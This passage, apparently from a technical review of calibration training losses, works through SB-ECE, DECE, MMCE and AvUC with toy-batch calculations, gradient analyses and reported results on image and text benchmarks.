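The derivatives at T = 0.01 resemble those of NLL, but this is partly luck. Lowering the confidence of a wrong prediction from 0.9 moves it from an overconfident bin to an underconfident one, which reduces the calibration error in both. If instead all five predictions at 0.9 are right and only two of the five at 0.7 are, the upper bin is underconfident and the lower one overconfident, so every sₘ and every derivative changes sign. At 0.7, the derivative is then +0.139 for the right predictions and −0.002 for the wrong ones, so gradient descent lowers the confidence of the right predictions and barely changes that of the wrong ones. That may reduce the calibration error, but it makes the confidences a worse guide to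 which predictions are right, and the primary loss has to correct this.

If every bin errs in the same direction, the membership term vanishes, because a prediction's memberships always add up to 1 and so their derivatives add up to 0. For a network that is overconfident in every bin, SB-ECE with p = 1 is the mean confidence minus the accuracy, whatever T and M are. Its derivative with respect to each confidence is 1/n, as with hard bins. Softening the bins therefore doesn't change the loss or its gradient under uniform overconfidence, which is the classic reason for wanting a calibration loss.

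With p = 2, the term does not cancel wherever neighbouring bins have gaps of different sizes. It generally does not cancel in Barfoot and colleagues' segmentation loss either, because that loss weights all bins equally regardless of size.

It is hard to say in general whether a gradient that moves predictions between bins helps. With hard bins, a gradient step that pushes a prediction across a bin edge can raise the loss it was meant to lower, and this gradient removes that problem. But its direction depends on the errors of neighbouring bins, which are partly noise in a small batch. Karandikar's group did not try training with the memberships held constant, so we can't tell from their results how much this term contributes.

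### Choices left to tune

The user of SB-ECE has to choose T, the weight β, the number of bins and the batch size. Karandikar and colleagues used 15 bins and batches of 512 images. They then tuned T, β and the penalty on large network weights one at a time, fixing each at its best value before tuning the next.

The number of bins M and T need to be chosen together, because the overlap depends on T × M². With 15 bins and T = 0.01, a prediction at the centre of a middle bin has only 38% of its membership in that bin. At T = 0.0001, practically all of its membership is in that bin. With 15 bins, T ≈ 0.0011 gives the same overlap as the five-bin example at T = 0.01.

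Lane reports that SB-ECE is relatively insensitive to T between 0.0001 and 0.01. This roughly matches the toy batch, where SB-ECE with 15 bins is 0.200 at T = 0.0001 and 0.170 at T = 0.01. The gradient is much more sensitive to T than the value is. At the edge between two middle bins, the slope of the membership function is about 2 at T = 0.01 and 333 at T = 0.0001. When T is very small, most predictions get the same gradient as with hard bins, but the few near an edge can get an enormous one.

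Changing T also changes the size of the gradient and therefore the weight β that the calibration term needs, so tuning T and β one after the other can miss a better pair. Barfoot and colleagues, who use triangular soft bins, recommend fewer bins and a moderate or low weight. In their tests on heart scans, the Dice score fell more sharply once the calibration term had the same weight as each of the two primary losses.

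Soft bins don't remove the bias of small batches either. A higher T makes each bin average over more predictions, which reduces the noise but increases the cancellation, much as widening hard bins does. Karandikar et al. found no significant improvement in ECE from batches larger than 512.

### DECE: a second differentiable version

DECE, the differentiable ECE of Bohdal and colleagues, has the same outer formula as the simpler variant of SB-ECE with p = 1:

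DECE = Σₘ (Sₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|.

It differs in how it computes membership and accuracy. The membership function is a softmax over straight lines instead of squared distances:

uₘ(r) = softmaxₘ((wₘ r + bₘ)/τ).

Lane gives the slope wₘ as the bin's number, m, and bₘ as minus the sum of the upper edges of all the bins below it. Each time the confidence passes an edge, the next bin's line rises above the previous one's, and τ sets how gradual the change is. Bohdal's group used 15 bins and τ = 0.01.

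With bins of equal width, this turns out to be the same function as the one in SB-ECE. Expanding −(r − cₘ)² gives −r² + 2rcₘ − cₘ². The r² is common to all bins and cancels in the softmax, which leaves straight lines. If eₘ is the edge between bins m and m + 1, the ratio of their memberships is

- e^(2(r − eₘ)/(MT)) in SB-ECE
- e^((r − eₘ)/τ) in DECE

These are equal when T = 2τ/M. The settings of Bohdal's group therefore correspond to SB-ECE with T ≈ 0.0013.

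SB-ECE uses the bins' centres only to assign memberships, and these match DECE's once T is set accordingly. Its confidences are averages of the actual predictions. This weakens an objection from Bohdal and colleagues, who write that SB-ECE's estimates for the leftmost and rightmost bins can be very inaccurate because it uses the bins' centres. The objection would apply if Karandikar's SB-ECE took the centre of each bin as its confidence.

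DECE differs substantively in its accuracy term. It replaces the correctness a with the soft accuracy described earlier, which compares logits through steep sigmoids. Bohdal's group set the steepness to 100. If that number multiplies the difference between two logits, a lead of 0.05 for the true class gives a soft accuracy of 0.993, even though the same lead in a two-class problem means a confidence of only 0.51. The accuracy term therefore has a noticeable gradient only for nearly tied predictions.

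For those predictions, the gradient can point the wrong way. Raising accuracy closes the gap in an overconfident bin, but lowering accuracy closes it in an underconfident one, so turning a narrowly right prediction into a wrong one can reduce DECE. Treating correctness as a constant, as Kumar and colleagues did for MMCE, rules this out. The misdirected gradient would be consistent with the doubling of test error that Bohdal's group saw on CIFAR-10 when they added DECE directly to cross-entropy, although their experiment cannot confirm it as the cause.

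### How closely the surrogates follow ECE

Bohdal and colleagues compared DECE with hard-binned ECE while training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 350 epochs. The two measures had similar means, and their correlation was close to 1 and rose during training, for both raw values and ranks. SB-ECE followed ECE less closely. Since the membership functions can be made identical, that difference probably comes mostly from the temperature or the variant they used for SB-ECE. Karandikar and colleagues rely on the limit T → 0 and report no such correlation.

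Close agreement with ECE is a weak reason to choose a training loss, since hard-binned ECE is itself a poor one. Lowering T brings SB-ECE as close to ECE as one likes, but it also brings back the gradient of hard bins, with spikes at the bin edges.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) builds on soft bins to handle covariate shift, where the inputs a network receives in use differ from those it trained on. To calibrate the whole vector of class probabilities, it replaces the bins with anchor points in the space of these vectors, and each prediction belongs to the anchor points in varying degrees.

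A surrogate that closely follows binned ECE also inherits its biases. In *Towards Unbiased Calibration using Meta-Regularization*, Wang and Golebiowski (2023) argue that training on differentiable surrogates often produces biased calibration because of the binning. They propose a smooth calibration error that replaces the bins with a Gaussian kernel, which gives more weight to predictions with similar confidences.

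## Maximum mean calibration error: comparing predictions in pairs

Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain built MMCE from pairs of predictions instead of bins. Two predictions with similar confidences raise the loss if they err in the same direction and lower it if they err in opposite directions. The formula is derived from a more general test of calibration.

### Testing the residuals

Call a − r the residual of a prediction. It is 1 − r if the prediction is right and −r if it is wrong. In a calibrated classifier, the residuals at every confidence average to zero. They still do after we multiply each one by h(r), where h is any function of the confidence:

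E[(a − r) h(r)] = 0, for every h.

If the classifier is miscalibrated, some h gives an average other than zero. For example, if it is underconfident around 0.7, a function that is positive near 0.7 and zero elsewhere gives a positive average. The largest average over all allowed h is therefore a natural measure of miscalibration, but it is only useful if h is limited. Doubling h doubles the average, so the largest value over all continuous functions is always either zero or infinity, as Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019) point out in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*.

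Limiting h to values between −1 and 1 gives ECE without bins. The best h is then 1 wherever the classifier is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident. In the toy batch, h is −1 at 0.9 and 1 at 0.7, so the average is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2, which is the ECE.

Such an h can jump between neighbouring confidences, so ECE can jump too. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. A model that gives both inputs a probability of 0.5 for label 1 is perfectly calibrated. If it gives them 0.49 and 0.51 instead, its ECE is 0.49. MMCE avoids the jump by limiting how steep h can be as well as how large.

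### The kernel space and the pairwise formula

The limit comes from a kernel. Kumar and colleagues used the Laplacian kernel with a width of 0.4:

k(r, r′) = exp(−|r − r′| / 0.4).

The kernel is 1 for equal confidences, 0.61 for confidences 0.2 apart and 0.29 for confidences 0.5 apart. If one confidence, r′, is held fixed, the kernel is a function of the other, r, with a peak at r′. The kernel space (in full, a reproducing kernel Hilbert space) consists of all weighted sums of such functions and the functions that these sums converge to.

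Functions in this space have lengths and inner products, as vectors do. If the kernel is Laplacian, a function's length, or norm, grows with both its height and its slope, so a function with a norm of at most 1 cannot be very tall or very steep. The functions with a norm of at most 1 form the unit ball, and MMCE is the largest average of (a − r) h(r) over all functions h in that ball.

Finding the best h takes no search. The value of h at r equals the inner product of h with the peak at r. The average over a batch of n predictions is therefore the inner product of h with a single function,

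g(r) = (1/n) Σⱼ (aⱼ − rⱼ) k(r, rⱼ).

Among functions of norm 1, the one that points in the same direction as g has the largest inner product with it, and that product is the norm of g. So MMCE is the norm of g, and writing out its square gives

MMCE² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ − rᵢ)(aⱼ − rⱼ) k(rᵢ, rⱼ).

### MMCE on the toy batch

In the toy batch, the residuals add up to −1.5 for the five predictions at 0.9 and to 0.5 for the five at 0.7. The kernel between the two confidences is 0.607, so

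MMCE² = (1.5² + 0.5² − 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.607) / 10² = 0.0159,

and MMCE is 0.126, compared with an ECE of 0.2. The negative term is the partial cancellation between overconfidence at 0.9 and underconfidence at 0.7. If the predictions at 0.7 had been overconfident by 0.1 instead, the ECE would still be 0.2 but MMCE would be 0.185.

The best h in the unit ball is −0.95 at 0.9 and −0.33 at 0.7. It has the wrong sign at 0.7 because a function that changes sign over so short a distance must be steep, and steep functions have large norms. The h that gave the ECE, which is −1 at 0.9 and 1 at 0.7, has a norm of at least 2.25. Scaling it down to a norm of 1 would give an average of at most 0.089.

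The width of the kernel determines how much cancellation there is. At a width of 0.1, MMCE is 0.152. As the width grows, MMCE falls towards 0.1, the ECE with a single bin. *ESD* describes the width as one of the settings that users have to choose carefully, although Kumar's group used 0.4 for every dataset.

Błasiok and colleagues show that squared MMCE with a Laplacian kernel is the average result of a calculation with random bins. The calculation draws a bin width and an offset at random, adds up the residuals in each bin, squares the totals, adds the squares and divides by n². For a kernel width of 0.4, the bins are 0.8 wide on average. The confidences 0.9 and 0.7 share a bin in 61% of draws, where the result is 0.01, and fall into separate bins in the other 39%, where the result is 0.025. The average is again 0.0159. MMCE changes smoothly with the confidences because it averages over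 all positions of the bin edges.

### Three theorems

Kumar and colleagues proved three results about MMCE. The first is that, with a universal kernel, MMCE is zero if and only if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. A kernel is universal if functions in its space can approximate every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 arbitrarily closely. Perfect calibration makes every average zero, so MMCE is zero. Conversely, suppose the classifier is miscalibrated over some range of confidences. A continuous function with a narrow peak in that range gives a nonzero average, and so does a close enough approximation from the kernel space. The approximation may have a norm far above 1, but dividing it by its norm shrinks the average without making it zero, so MMCE is positive.

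The shrinkage can be severe, so universality alone does not make a kernel a good choice. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−(r − r′)²), is also universal, but Błasiok and colleagues constructed distributions of predictions and outcomes for which it gives an exponentially small error even though the miscalibration is not exponentially small. They also proved that this cannot happen with a Laplacian kernel of width 1, because MMCE is then at least a third of the largest average that any function with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1 can reach. Kumar's paper does not give this reason for using the Laplacian kernel.

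The second theorem bounds the sampling error. With probability above 1 − δ, the MMCE of n predictions differs from its true value by less than

√(K/n) × (4 + √(−2 log δ)),

where K is the largest value of k(r, r), here 1. The reason is that g is an average of n independent terms, each with a norm of at most √K, and such an average typically strays from its expectation by about √(K/n). The norm of g cannot change by more than g itself does. As a guarantee for a single batch, the bound is too loose to be useful, since for 128 predictions and 95% probability it is 0.57. The actual error is much smaller. For 128 calibrated predictions at a confidence of 0.9, the root-mean-square MMCE is 0.027.

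The third theorem is that MMCE is at most √K × ECE, so with this kernel MMCE never exceeds ECE. This holds because each confidence contributes its gap times a peak of norm at most √K, and the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. The theorem applies to ECE without bins, but binned ECE can be smaller than MMCE. For the toy batch, ECE with a single bin is 0.1 and MMCE is 0.126.

There is no bound in the other direction, which would be more useful for training because it would guarantee that lowering MMCE also lowers ECE. In the example from Błasiok and colleagues, where the two probabilities are 0.49 and 0.51, MMCE is 0.077 and ECE is 0.49. As the probabilities move closer together, MMCE falls to zero and ECE rises to 0.5. This is arguably a fault of ECE, because the model is very close to one that is perfectly calibrated.

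### The gradient

With correctness held constant, the derivative of MMCE with respect to one confidence is

∂MMCE/∂rᵢ = [−g(rᵢ) + (aᵢ − rᵢ) g′(rᵢ)] / (n × MMCE).

The first term is the same for all predictions at a given confidence. It lowers their confidence where g is negative, that is, where overconfidence dominates nearby. The second term, like the membership term in SB-ECE, depends on whether the prediction is right. The Laplacian kernel has a kink where two confidences are equal, and the figures below use a slope of zero there.

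| Prediction | Hard-binned ECE | MMCE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, right | +0.100 | +0.089 |
| 0.9, wrong | +0.100 | +0.149 |
| 0.7, right | −0.100 | −0.022 |
| 0.7, wrong | −0.100 | +0.159 |

On this batch, MMCE lowers the confidence of wrong predictions more than that of right ones at 0.9. At 0.7, it lowers the confidence of the wrong prediction and slightly raises that of the right ones. But the average derivative at 0.7 is +0.014, so a gradient step lowers the mean confidence of a group that is already underconfident. SB-ECE did the same with wide bins, at T = 0.04. With a kernel width of 0.1, the average derivative would be −0.033, and the step would raise the group's mean confidence.

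Huang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Calibration-Aware Bayesian Learning*, tried to improve on MMCE by no longer holding correctness constant. They replaced the confidence with a smoothed maximum of the class probabilities, and correctness with the soft rank that Bohdal's group had used in DECE, computed from probabilities instead of logits. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts on 20 topics, this fully differentiable version gave a lower ECE than the original MMCE and did not affect accuracy. A gradient through correctness therefore does not always do the damage that Bohdal's group saw when they added DECE directly to cross-entropy, although this is a single comparison on one dataset.

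### Why pairing might restrain overconfidence

According to Kumar and colleagues, the main difference between NLL and MMCE is that NLL scores each prediction on its own. In their example, one prediction in a batch is wrong at a confidence of 0.99 and all the others are right at confidences near 1. NLL keeps pushing the confidence of the correct predictions towards 1, but MMCE pairs each of them with the confident mistake, and these pairs push the correct predictions' confidence down.

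Suppose that 99 predictions are right at 0.999 and one is wrong at 0.99. The residuals add up to 0.099 − 0.99 = −0.891, so g is negative at all of these confidences and the gradient lowers them until they reach about 0.99, which is the accuracy. Binned ECE would have much the same effect, since all 100 predictions would share a bin. The restraint on confidence therefore comes from computing the calibration error over a group of predictions. The kernel makes the influence of a mistake fade gradually with distance.

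Tests on 20 Newsgroups and two sets of film reviews provide some evidence that the restraint works, since the NLL on test data rose less during training with MMCE than without it. But MMCE can restrain confidence only when the training batch contains mistakes. If every prediction is right, all the residuals are positive and MMCE pushes confidence towards 1, just as NLL does. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that MMCE cannot prevent overfitting in that case.

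### Cost and batch size

The number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size. A batch of 128 has 16,384 pairs, but each needs only a few operations on two numbers, which is very little work compared with running a large network. Kumar's group found that training time per epoch increased by at most 10%.

They found that batches of about 100 were enough. Most of their experiments used 128, but they kept the default of 25 for one set of film reviews and used 1,500 for a set of phone-sensor recordings. MMCE probably works with so few predictions largely because its wide kernel compares nearly every prediction with every other one, whereas 15 bins would split the same batch into small groups. The drawback of the wide kernel is the cancellation seen in the toy batch.

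For large evaluation sets, Błasiok and colleagues recommend averaging over a random sample of the pairs, for example ten times as many pairs as there are predictions. Widmann and colleagues give two unbiased estimates of squared MMCE. One uses each prediction in only one pair, and the other uses all pairs except those of a prediction with itself. Both estimates can be negative, so they cannot simply replace squared MMCE under the square root in the training loss.

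### What reweighting does

Kumar and colleagues don't recommend MMCE in the form described so far. Networks make fewer mistakes on training data than on test data, so a training batch understates how often confident predictions are wrong. They therefore reweighted the predictions so that the right ones and the wrong ones count equally in total. If a batch has n₁ right predictions and n₀ wrong ones, weighted MMCE is the square root of

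Σ rᵢ rⱼ k(rᵢ, rⱼ) / n₀² over pairs of wrong predictions

+ Σ (1 − rᵢ)(1 − rⱼ) k(rᵢ, rⱼ) / n₁² over pairs of right predictions

− 2 Σ (1 − rᵢ) rⱼ k(rᵢ, rⱼ) / (n₀n₁) over pairs of a right prediction i and a wrong prediction j.

Kumar's paper mixes up the symbols for the batch size and the number of correct predictions when it defines the weights, but Huang and colleagues give the same formula with consistent notation.

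The reweighting changes where the minimum lies. If every prediction has the same confidence r, all the kernel values are 1 and the three sums reduce to r² + (1 − r)² − 2r(1 − r) = (2r − 1)². Weighted MMCE is therefore |2r − 1| whatever the accuracy, as long as the batch contains both right and wrong predictions, and its minimum is at r = 0.5. If all confidences are 0.9 and 90% of the predictions are right, the classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its weighted MMCE is 0.8.

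When confidences vary, weighted MMCE is zero if the classifier would be calibrated on data where half of its predictions were wrong. In terms of odds (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong), the condition at each confidence is

odds of the confidence = odds of the accuracy at that confidence / odds of the overall accuracy.

With an overall accuracy of 90%, the divisor is 9. Predictions that are right 99% of the time have odds of 99. Dividing by 9 gives odds of 11, so their ideal confidence under weighted MMCE is 0.917. For predictions that are right 90% of the time, the ideal confidence is 0.5.

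On the toy batch, overall accuracy is 0.7 and weighted MMCE is 0.60. The group at confidence 0.7 has an accuracy of 0.8, but its ideal confidence under weighted MMCE is 0.63. The ideal for the group at 0.9 is 0.39, which a two-class network cannot output for its predicted class. So the weighted version lowers the confidence of both groups, including the underconfident one.

The idea makes sense as a way to compensate for scarce training errors, but equal weighting is a very strong correction. Suppose that a network gets 99% of the training images and 93% of the test images right, and that the confidences of right predictions have the same distribution in both sets, as do those of wrong predictions. To be calibrated on the test set, the network should divide its training odds by about 7, because the overall odds of being right fall from 99 to 13.3. Equal weighting divides them by 99. A weighting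 under which 7% of the predictions counted as wrong would make the right correction, but choosing it would require knowing the test accuracy in advance.

In practice the primary loss limits how far the weighted term lowers confidence, and the result depends on β. In a two-class problem where 90% of the predictions are right and all have the same confidence, with NLL averaged over the batch, the total loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.9 for β = 0, at 0.75 for β = 0.4, and at 0.5 for any β of 0.8 or more. Tuning β on held-out data can therefore find a value that roughly offsets the overconfidence from overfitting. The term works much like a penalty on confidence, except that it depends on where the mistakes are.

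*ESD* also interprets the weighting as a response to overfitting. Its experiments instead used unweighted MMCE, computed on training examples excluded from the NLL, which addresses overfitting without moving the minimum away from calibration.

### Weighted MMCE, unweighted MMCE and kernel regression

Kumar and colleagues compared the two versions on seven combinations of network and dataset. They also tried a more direct use of a kernel, which estimates the accuracy at each confidence by kernel regression, a weighted average of the correctness of nearby predictions:

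â(rᵢ) = Σⱼ k(rᵢ, rⱼ) aⱼ / Σⱼ k(rᵢ, rⱼ).

The loss is then the sum of (rᵢ − â(rᵢ))². The table gives the results in per cent.

| Dataset and network | ECE, NLL only | ECE, kernel regression | ECE, unweighted MMCE | ECE, weighted MMCE | Accuracy, unweighted | Accuracy, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 93.2 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
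| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 4.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 95.0 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 15.0 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 77.1 | 76.6 |
| Phone sensors, LSTM | 7.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups, CNN | 16.5 | 18.8 | 15.8 | 6.5 | 75.1 | 73.9 |
| IMDB reviews, attention network | 4.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 86.6 | 86.3 |

Weighting lowered ECE in six of the seven cases, often by more than half. The paper says it also significantly boosted accuracy in most cases, but its table shows higher accuracy in only three. Unweighted MMCE, the version the three theorems describe, improved on NLL in every case but sometimes only slightly, with an ECE of 4.1 instead of 4.6 for ResNet-110 and 15.8 instead of 16.5 on 20 Newsgroups. Most of the improvement in those two cases therefore came from the weighting, which the theorems don't cover.

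An entropy penalty, which only rewards spread-out probabilities, did about as well on ECE, averaging 3.1% over the seven cases against 3.7% for weighted MMCE. But it led to far fewer confident predictions. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, 7% of test predictions had a confidence above 0.99 with the entropy penalty, compared with 72% with weighted MMCE. More than 96% of these confident predictions were correct with either method. Kumar and colleagues make a similar argument when they compare MMCE with temperature scaling.

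Kernel regression raised ECE in two cases and helped little in several others. That surprised Kumar's group, because the regression estimate converges faster than MMCE as the number of predictions grows. They suspected that the kernels in the denominator make the gradient unhelpful.

The smoothing itself may also be a cause. Suppose half of a network's predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and half have 0.7, and both groups are perfectly calibrated. With the same kernel, the estimated accuracies are 0.82 and 0.78, because each estimate includes outcomes from the other group. The loss therefore pulls the confidences together, as the variant of SB-ECE with individual confidences does, whereas MMCE is zero. *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, by Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko, later used kernel estimates of accuracy again, with a method designed to have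 little bias. Widmann and colleagues extended MMCE to the full vector of class probabilities, and *Calibration by Distribution Matching* offers trainable kernel measures for regression as well.

### Whether MMCE is a proper scoring rule

Kumar and colleagues conclude from their first theorem that MMCE is a proper scoring rule, but it cannot be strictly proper, because an uninformative predictor can score as well as the true probabilities. In the screening example, a classifier that reports the true probability for each patient has a true MMCE of zero, which is the minimum, as propriety requires. The base-rate predictor, which calls every patient healthy at a confidence of 0.9, also scores zero. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so the true probabilities score better under it than the base rate does. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) uses cross-entropy as its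 primary loss, rather than focal loss or label smoothing, because it is strictly proper.

Every calibration measure produces this tie when data are unlimited, because the measure must be zero for every calibrated predictor. Błasiok and colleagues point out that a proper score such as the Brier score is not a calibration measure, because a calibrated forecast of 0.5 for a fair coin still scores above zero.

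In finite batches the two predictors no longer tie exactly. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, call a measure truthful if its expected value on a random sample is lowest when the predictor outputs the true probabilities. ECE is not truthful. In their example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A predictor that outputs them has an unbinned ECE of at least 1/3, because no two predictions are equal and each is compared with its own outcome. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE close to zero on a large sample.

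The algebra that Hartline and colleagues use to prove their own measure truthful also fits squared MMCE. Pairs of different predictions measure calibration alone, but each prediction is also paired with itself, which contributes its squared residual. The expected value on a random batch is therefore

(1 − 1/n) × true MMCE² + (1/n) × E[(a − r)²].

The second part is a small multiple of the Brier score, which is strictly proper. Suppose that half the predictions are right with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.7. Squared MMCE averages 0.15/n for a network that outputs these probabilities and 0.16/n for one that always predicts 0.8. With a batch of 128, the difference is about 0.00008, which is far too small for a network to learn from.

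The square root in the training loss reverses this small advantage. For the same batch size, MMCE averages about 0.029 for the informative network and 0.028 for the constant one. Weighted MMCE is not proper in any sense, since it is 0.8 for the calibrated screening classifier and would be zero if the classifier's confidence were lowered to 0.5.

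## Accuracy versus uncertainty: AvUC and its soft form

SB-ECE and MMCE compare confidence with accuracy over groups of predictions. Accuracy-versus-uncertainty calibration (AvUC) has a simpler goal, which is for a network to be certain when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020) turned this goal into a training loss in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, and Karandikar and colleagues later introduced a soft version, S-AvUC. The goal differs from calibration because, among predictions made with a confidence of 0.7, a calibrated network is as certain about the wrong ones as about the right ones.

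### Four counts and their soft stand-ins

AvUC measures uncertainty by the entropy of the class probabilities, h = −Σ pₖ log pₖ. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and log K when all K classes are equally likely. A prediction counts as uncertain if its entropy is above a threshold and as certain otherwise. Together with correctness, this gives four counts:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
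|---|---|---|
| Right (accurate) | AC | AU |
| Wrong (inaccurate) | IC | IU |

AC and IU are the wanted cases. Their share of the batch is called AvU, and the loss is minus its logarithm:

AvUC = −log AvU = log(1 + (AU + IC) / (AC + IU)).

If the toy batch comes from a two-class problem, the entropy is 0.33 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.61 at 0.7. With a threshold between these entropies, AC is 3, IC is 2, AU is 4 and IU is 1. AvU is therefore 0.4 and the loss is 0.92.

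Whole-number counts have no useful gradient. Krishnan and Tickoo therefore let each prediction add a product of two factors to its count, instead of 1:

- right and certain: r × (1 − tanh h)
- right and uncertain: r × tanh h
- wrong and certain: (1 − r) × (1 − tanh h)
- wrong and uncertain: (1 − r) × tanh h

The factor tanh h is 0 at zero entropy and approaches 1 as entropy grows. Its maximum is 0.98 with ten classes and 0.6 with two. The other factor, r or 1 − r, stands in for correctness. Krishnan and Tickoo justify this by saying that the predicted class's probability tends to 1 when the prediction is right and to 0 when it is wrong. The probability cannot tend to 0 for wrong predictions, because the largest of K probabilities is never below 1/K. In an overconfident network, it is often close to 1 even for mistakes.

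The threshold is the midpoint between the mean entropies of the right and wrong predictions in the first few epochs, which run without AvUC. In the toy batch these means are 0.49 and 0.42, so the threshold is 0.45. Krishnan and Tickoo also tried optimising AvU over a range of thresholds instead of fixing one, which took more computation and gave similar results.

### Results in Bayesian networks

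Krishnan and Tickoo developed the AvUC loss mainly for variational Bayesian networks, in which each weight is a normal distribution with a learned mean and spread. To make a prediction, the program draws many sets of weights, runs the network with each and averages the probabilities. The entropy of the average is high if the individual runs have high entropy or if they give high probability to different classes. The usual training loss for such a network is the expected NLL plus a penalty that keeps the weight distributions close to a chosen prior. Krishnan and Tickoo added AvUC to this loss, multiplied by a coefficient β of 3.

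They tested a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet and a 20-layer one on CIFAR-10, using clean images and 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths. The table gives the mean ECE at the highest strength.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.194 | 0.315 |
| Ordinary network with temperature scaling | 0.160 | 0.199 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.088 | 0.161 |
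| Bayesian network | 0.119 | 0.239 |
| Bayesian network with AvUC | 0.054 | 0.137 |

AvUC roughly halved the Bayesian network's ECE on ImageNet and gave the lowest ECE on both datasets. Results on proper scoring rules were mixed. On ImageNet, the ensemble had a better NLL (4.60 against 4.71) and Brier score (0.888 against 0.900). On CIFAR-10, AvUC had a better NLL (1.63 against 1.78), but the ensemble had a marginally better Brier score.

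AvUC also helped the Bayesian network recognise unfamiliar inputs. Krishnan and Tickoo tested the CIFAR-10 network on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. With AvUC, the chance that such a photograph got a higher entropy than an ordinary test image rose from 93.9% to 99.4%. One would expect this kind of gain from a loss that rewards separating good predictions from bad ones.

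On blurred CIFAR-10 images, ECE fell as the weight on the loss, β, increased to 3, then rose as β increased further. Accuracy hardly changed.

### Certain mistakes cost less as they become more certain

When Karandikar and colleagues added AvUC to ordinary networks, they got poorly calibrated models. They suspected that the factors r and 1 − r were the cause. In a two-class problem, a wrong prediction at a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.1 × 0.686 = 0.069 to IC, one of the two unwanted counts. At a confidence of 0.99 it adds only 0.01 × 0.944 = 0.009. The entropy factor rises, as it should, but the factor 1 − r falls much faster. With two classes, a wrong prediction's contribution to IC always shrinks as its confidence rises, so gradient descent makes mistakes that are already certain even more certain.

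Accurate but uncertain predictions have a similar problem. Their contribution to AU, r × tanh h, is largest at a confidence of about 0.73. Below that point, gradient descent can reduce the contribution by lowering the confidence further. The two counts that the loss tries to increase, accurate-certain and inaccurate-uncertain, don't have this problem because the two factors in each contribution rise or fall together as confidence changes.

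A network with confidence near 1 on every input has an AvUC loss near 0, however many mistakes it makes, because its mistakes all fall into IC, where they add almost nothing. Krishnan and Tickoo write that the loss is 0 only when all correct predictions are certain and all wrong ones are uncertain. That is true for the whole-number counts but not for the soft version they trained with.

AvUC can still improve calibration in ordinary networks. When Krishnan and Tickoo trained an ordinary 20-layer ResNet with it, ECE fell from 4.6% to 3.4% on clean CIFAR-10 images and from 31.5% to 23.2% at the highest level of corruption. They also used AvUC to fit a temperature after training, which gave an ECE of 2.1% on clean images and 27.7% on the most corrupted ones. This second result is odd because the printed loss goes to 0 as the temperature does. Presumably the search stopped at a local minimum,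 or the code differs from the formula.

Other researchers have continued to use the original AvUC loss outside Bayesian networks. For example, *Improving Deep Learning Model Calibration for Cardiac Applications* (2024) adds it to the cross-entropy loss of an otherwise unchanged classifier.

### Stopping the gradient

To test their explanation, Karandikar's group kept the AvUC formula but treated r and 1 − r as constants during backpropagation, so gradients flowed only through the entropy factors. They called this AvUC-GS, for gradient stopping. On the toy batch, with the threshold at 0.45, the loss has these derivatives with respect to confidence (gradient descent lowers confidence where the derivative is positive):

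| Prediction | AvUC | AvUC-GS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, right | −0.554 | −0.400 |
| 0.9, wrong | −0.133 | +0.054 |
| 0.7, right | +0.035 | −0.113 |
| 0.7, wrong | +0.162 | +0.040 |

AvUC has the wrong sign in the second and third rows, and gradient stopping corrects both. The table below gives the ablation results in per cent. The ECE here uses squared gaps and bins with equal numbers of predictions.

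| Dataset and primary loss | No secondary loss | AvUC | AvUC-GS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, NLL | 9.10 | 11.4 | 6.21 |
| CIFAR-100, focal loss | 4.66 | 5.68 | 3.38 |
| CIFAR-100, squared error | 4.17 | 4.27 | 4.31 |
| CIFAR-10, NLL | 5.59 | 5.27 | 4.94 |
| CIFAR-10, focal loss | 5.45 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| CIFAR-10, squared error | 6.58 | 3.64 | 5.44 |
| ImageNet, NLL | 3.81 | 3.48 | 3.84 |

The averages are 5.6% without a secondary loss, 5.0% with AvUC and 4.2% with AvUC-GS. Karandikar and colleagues conclude that the misdirected gradients caused the failure. The first two rows support this conclusion well, because AvUC raised ECE there and AvUC-GS lowered it. In the first row, AvUC also lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, compared with only 0.4 for AvUC-GS. The other rows are less convincing. AvUC lowered ECE in four of the seven settings even with its gradients misdirected, and AvUC-GS did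 better than AvUC in only three. The formulas show that the gradients are misdirected, but the harm seems to depend on the dataset and the primary loss.

Gradient stopping also leaves a smaller flaw in place. The factor 1 − r still scales the gradient, so the gradient for a mistake at 0.99 is less than a quarter as large as for one at 0.9, even though the mistake at 0.99 is worse.

### A soft threshold

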